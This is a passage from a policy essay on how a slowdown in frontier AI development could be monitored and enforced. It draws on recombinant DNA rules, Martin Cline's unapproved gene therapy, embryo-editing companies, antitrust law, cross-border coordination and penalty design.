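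The window could also be shorter than Gan assumes, because research may be speeding up. METR estimates that Anthropic, a leading company, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If only the leader has sped up, it will be further ahead when a pause begins, and the window will be longer. But if followers can make the same improvements, their research will be faster from the first day of the pause. In Gan's model, doubling the speed of a follower's research has the same effect as starting the pause a year late, so the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 6.9. At triple the speed, the agreement could not start at all.

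The parties would therefore need a good estimate of how fast a rival could go if it cheated. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's plausible range for that company was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the follower's research speed were uncertain by the same factors, the pause might be supportable until month 14, or not at all.

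## Whom the agreement binds, and what a breach costs

Even accurate monitoring cannot sustain a pause if a capable party never joined it, or if a violator gains more from a breach than it loses from the penalty. The American rules on recombinant DNA had both weaknesses. They did not bind private companies, and their main penalty mattered only to people who wanted government grants.

### Martin Cline's patients

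Martin Cline ran the division of haematology and oncology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In July 1980 he became the first scientist known to have tried genetic engineering on people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). His two patients had beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He hoped to give their blood cells a healthy copy of the faulty gene.

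Cline and his colleagues had applied to UCLA's human subjects committee in May 1979. Their evidence came from mice, whose bone marrow they had destroyed with radiation and replaced with cells carrying the new gene. They had used a poison to kill any cells that lacked the gene. Even then, the gene worked only weakly and briefly.

The university's biosafety committee also had to review the experiment, because the DNA was recombinant. To avoid that review, Cline's group proposed cutting the DNA into fragments before treatment, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan considers this version arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patients, and the group had never tested it in animals. The human subjects committee wanted outside opinions. Cline resisted, because he did not want rivals to learn his ideas, and the committee let him reject direct competitors as reviewers.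 All four consultants it then chose called the experiment premature.

Cline did not wait for UCLA's committee to decide. On 10 July 1980, at Hadassah University Hospital in Israel, he irradiated some of a 21-year-old woman's bone marrow and gave her 700 million treated blood cells. He repeated the treatment the next day. On 15 and 16 July he treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples in much the same way. The committee rejected his application on 17 July.

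He had no valid approval for what he did. Hadassah's reviewers had relied on his promise not to use recombinant DNA, and he had told both patients he would not use it. He used it anyway, partly because he had no means of cutting it up in Israel or Italy.

Rumours soon spread among blood researchers. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who was also interested in gene therapy, mentioned them to John Fletcher, the bioethicist at the agency's hospital. Fletcher telephoned Cline at a hotel in Montreal, and Cline denied having done the experiments. On 8 September the director of the NIH's office for human subjects wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask about them. In October Paul Jacobs reported the story on the front page of the *Los Angeles Times*, and UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily while it investigated.

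The public learned of the treatments after three months, less than half the time that He Jiankui's confidants kept quiet. The rumour reached a competitor at the agency that wrote the rules, which also had an office responsible for asking questions, but both patients had already been treated.

The investigations ended in May 1981 and found that Cline had broken both the human subjects rules and the recombinant DNA guidelines. He had resigned as head of his department by then. The NIH ended several of his grants, and for three years he had to attach its report to new applications for federal money or for this kind of research. (*Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, an article from 2019, says that he lost all his federal funding. Cook-Deegan drew on the NIH's case files, so "several grants" is probably right.)

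Two sets of rules still applied to Cline when he worked abroad. The guidelines covered any experiment with molecules made using federal money. The human subjects rules covered researchers at any institution that had signed an agreement with the government, whoever paid for the work and wherever they did it. Neither would have covered a doctor at a private clinic with no federal grants.

Cline argued that nobody else in the country had quite his combination of skills. Cook-Deegan finds it hard to believe that Cline was acting mainly for his patients, since he had misled them and had little evidence that the treatment could work. Both patients survived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment swift and fair. It mostly damaged Cline's reputation, so it was also well chosen if he wanted fame.

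The case also helped bring about the NIH's national review of gene therapy, which *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2021) traces to a plan published in January 1984.

### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

Congress considered several bills that would have extended the recombinant DNA rules to private laboratories. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how they failed. One major bill in each house got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress took no action on a milder 1980 bill that would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing. Some states and cities passed their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did recombinant DNA research in the city, including companies.

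Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Some, including Eli Lilly, asked the NIH for permission to grow recombinant bacteria in batches of more than 10 litres, which they needed for manufacturing. In *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported no evidence that any company had broken the rules.

The NIH had no authority to enforce its rules on companies, which weakens that finding. If a company had broken them, outsiders would probably have found out only from an employee or an accident. The same report questioned how well voluntary compliance would work, partly because the NIH saw its job as promoting research and did not want to be a regulator.

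Companies did have good reasons to comply. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment named three: public criticism, the possible loss of insurance, and greater liability if someone sued. Courts and insurers could act without the NIH's permission. A company that ignored a widely accepted safety standard and then had an accident would look negligent in court, and an insurer, knowing this, could refuse to cover it.

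Compliance was also getting easier. By July 1981 the NIH had exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. Earlier that year David Baltimore, who had signed the original call for a pause, had proposed with a colleague to make the guidelines voluntary for everyone and drop the penalties, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH money. A company that disliked the rules in 1979 could reasonably expect them to be looser by 1981, so it had little reason to break them openly.

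Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic method of recombinant DNA, and said it would require companies that licensed the method to follow the guidelines. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, finds little evidence that the use of the technology was effectively regulated in practice. But the idea is sensible, because the owner of something every developer needs can set conditions even where the government has no authority.

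Genentech, which Herbert Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a lawful way around the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind. Boyer did not want to work in one, so in early 1977 he arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA and did not restrict synthetic genes in the same way. By December, Genentech had used this method to produce a different human hormone in bacteria. The workaround was consistent with the guidelines' purpose here, since an artificial gene was probably safer because the chemists knew exactly what was in it.

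Industry was much less willing to disclose its work. About two decades later, BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, said a proposed revision of the guidelines was unlawful because it would reveal trade secrets. An AI slowdown would call for this kind of disclosure from the start.

The pressures that worked on biotechnology companies would also be less effective at making AI companies comply with a slowdown. Insurers worry about models that harm people, and a model trained two weeks earlier than the agreement allows may harm nobody. Liability would give a company a reason to make its models safer, but only an indirect reason to build them more slowly.

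### Embryo editing with private money

Most countries with rules on heritable editing forbid it. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues published a survey of policies in 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it, and many of the other 31 had no relevant rule.

These bans take very different legal forms:

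| Country | Form of the ban | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Criminal law of 1990 | Up to five years in prison |
| United Kingdom | Licensing law that forbids implanting a genetically altered embryo, with an exception for mitochondrial replacement | Up to ten years in prison |
| Canada | Criminal law of 2004 | Up to ten years in prison and a fine of C$500,000 |
| China | Criminal law since March 2021 | Up to seven years in prison |
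| United States | Yearly budget provision that stops the drug regulator from considering applications | No specific crime, though an unauthorised trial would break drug law |

China adopted its law after He Jiankui's case, in which prosecutors had to rely on a general offence of practising medicine without a licence. South Africa's position is unclear because its 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for heritable editing, while its health legislation appears to forbid it.

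In most U.S. states, a privately funded company can legally edit embryos in the laboratory. Federal law denies it public money and, in effect, permission for a clinical trial. The funding restriction does not affect a company that does not want a grant, and a company can avoid the trial restriction by working abroad.

In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group. They considered the technique unsafe and saw few medical needs that other methods could not meet. They also had a commercial reason for restraint, as biotechnology companies did in the 1970s. Their members mostly develop treatments that do not affect patients' children, and a scandal over edited babies could damage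 that business. Their statement did not bind anyone outside their membership.

At least three American companies were pursuing embryo editing by the end of 2025:

- Preventive, which the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington co-founded, announced in October that it had raised $30 million. It said it would study whether embryo editing could be made safe and would not proceed to patients if it could not.
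- Manhattan Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded, said it wanted to correct mutations that cause serious diseases, not enhance healthy children. It planned to start with animals.
- Bootstrap Bio was more open to enhancement and had discussed running its first trials in Honduras.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Harrington denied that the company was rushing towards a pregnancy.

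Critics doubted that embryo editing was needed and that its limits would hold. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, has argued that couples at risk of passing on a disease can nearly always have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. If so, the market for correcting mutations is small, and investors who want a large return may push a company towards enhancement. The law professor Hank Greely warned against bringing Silicon Valley's habit of breaking things to reproduction, where it would harm babies.

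The companies' limits are promises they can revise. The human subjects rules applied to Cline even when he worked abroad. A law that applied to American companies and researchers wherever they worked would close most of the gap that private money and foreign clinics have opened.

### Who could enforce a slowdown among American companies

The simplest arrangement would be a contract in which the leading AI companies agreed on a limit on how fast they develop AI and on damages for breaking it. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their loss. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that broke the agreement might owe no damages, and the companies that kept it could still be sued for making it.

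In a close precedent from 1969, the US Justice Department accused the leading American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain such work. An AI slowdown would have a very different purpose, but a good purpose may not be much of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap work would endanger the public. The court left it to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous in a particular industry.

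On 18 September 2026, less than two weeks after the industry's leaders began publicly calling for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers may struggle to win, because competitors who say or do similar things have not necessarily agreed to do them, and each company can lawfully decide to slow down by itself. But a signed agreement on speed would give later plaintiffs the evidence that these subscribers may lack.

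Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation, ABC News reported. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Companies can usually share safety research and agree on ways to test models with little legal risk, as other industries do when they set technical standards. Limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei also wants, are much closer to an agreement to restrict output.

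For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November whether safety talks should be exempt from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could also protect companies that use the talks to discuss prices or shut out smaller rivals. But guidance only tells companies what the government intends to do, so it would not have stopped the September suit, which private customers brought.

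Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is unclear whether the law could cover an agreement to build something more slowly, since its main purpose is to ensure that the country has the supplies it needs.

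The clearest solution is an act of Congress that sets the limit, names an agency to enforce it and provides for penalties. Amodei's principles for legislation take this approach. Companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with one another, and they can lobby for it together because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. The law would also bind companies that never volunteered, whereas the White House Accord covers six companies and does not include Microsoft or Amazon.

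### Developers in other countries

A national law would still not bind foreign developers. The whaling moratorium has likewise never bound Norway, which formally objected to it. Norway therefore hunts minke whales openly, and no inspection system could find it in breach.

How much a developer outside the agreement matters depends on how far behind it is. Finke uses an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that this gap had varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average.

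Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction r of their earlier speed while a follower that is L months behind continues at that earlier speed. The follower catches up after

L / (1 − r) months.

If the leaders slow to half speed, a developer seven months behind catches up in 14 months, and one three months behind catches up in six. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, these times double to 28 and 12 months. The real times should be longer because, as in Gan's model, a slower leader leaves its followers less to learn from. Even so, a slowdown that leaves out China would probably gain one or two years at most before the leaders had to choose between speeding up and losing their lead.

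Open-weight models cause a further problem because their developers cannot recall them. A company in a waiting period could not use its own newest model for research, but a rival outside the agreement could download a model only slightly weaker and use it immediately. An agreement could forbid its members to release the weights of their most capable models, but it could do little about models already public.

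The United States and China have taken a first step towards coordination. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in a false alarm, since a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it before reacting. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, served much the same purpose. But reporting incidents does not commit either country to a limit on training. A hotline also provides no inspectors and no penalty for failing to report an incident, and a government that wanted to hide a breakout would not use it.

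In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argued that slowing from an extreme pace to a fast one would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because a country with slightly fewer missiles could still deter an attack, whereas a small lead in self-improving AI might grow.

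Finke assumes that great powers would have few material reasons to keep an agreement, and that breaking it would mainly damage their reputation. Reputation matters more if a country expects to go on trading with the others. The Montreal Protocol made the penalty concrete by barring its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join lost access to the largest suppliers and customers.

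Members of an AI agreement could restrict chips in the same way, but they have less to threaten China with because the United States already restricts sales of its best chips there. The United States could offer to relax those controls in return for verified restraint. Amodei wants to keep them because they help preserve the lead that gives the United States room to slow down. More chips would also let China move faster if it later broke the agreement.

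### Comparing the penalties

A penalty P deters a party that cares only about expected gains if

q × P > G,

where q is the chance that someone proves the breach in time to punish it and G is the gain from the breach. Nobody measured these quantities in the biology cases, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Case or rule | Penalty | Likely gain from a breach | Was the penalty large by comparison? |
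|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin gene, San Francisco, 1977 | None from the NIH or the university | A scientific first and a valuable patent | No |
| Cline, 1980 | Lost his post and several grants | Fame as the first gene therapist | Yes |
| Texas A&M, 2006–07 | $1 million and a halt to work with dangerous microbes | Avoiding an embarrassing report | Yes, mostly because of the halt |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Three years in prison and a fine | Fame and possibly a business | Yes |
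| EcoHealth Alliance, 2019–25 | Five years without federal funds | Little, apart from uninterrupted work | Yes, but it came very late |
| White House Accord | None | Savings on controls and audits | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Up to $1 million per violation | An earlier or cheaper model | No |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | An earlier or cheaper model | Possibly, for a large company |

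Large penalties did not stop Cline or He Jiankui. Both seem to have expected success to justify their actions, and He Jiankui could not have known his sentence in advance. A penalty deters best when people know about it beforehand and believe that someone will impose it. Cook-Deegan notes that most molecular biologists still recognised Cline's name more than 15 years later, so his example may have deterred others.

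For AI, the gain from a breach is so large that ordinary fines would do little to deter it. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, about every 13 minutes. If a month's lead is worth $1 billion to that company and the breach has an even chance of being proved, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. The EU's maximum fine reaches that level only for companies with worldwide revenue above about $67 billion, and the EU's law does not limit the speed of development anyway.

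Cline's punishment suggests a better design, because it took away the kind of thing he had hoped to gain. A company that breaks a speed limit gains time, so the penalty could be a delay. If the company starts using a new model 30 days early and has a 50% chance of being caught, the delay for a proven breach should be longer than 60 days. Nobody would have to estimate how much money a lead is worth, and a rich company could not simply pay to go faster. The regulator would need the power to stop the company from using the model, and would have to act within weeks. A delay that began a year later, after the company had built its next model, would not take back the lead.
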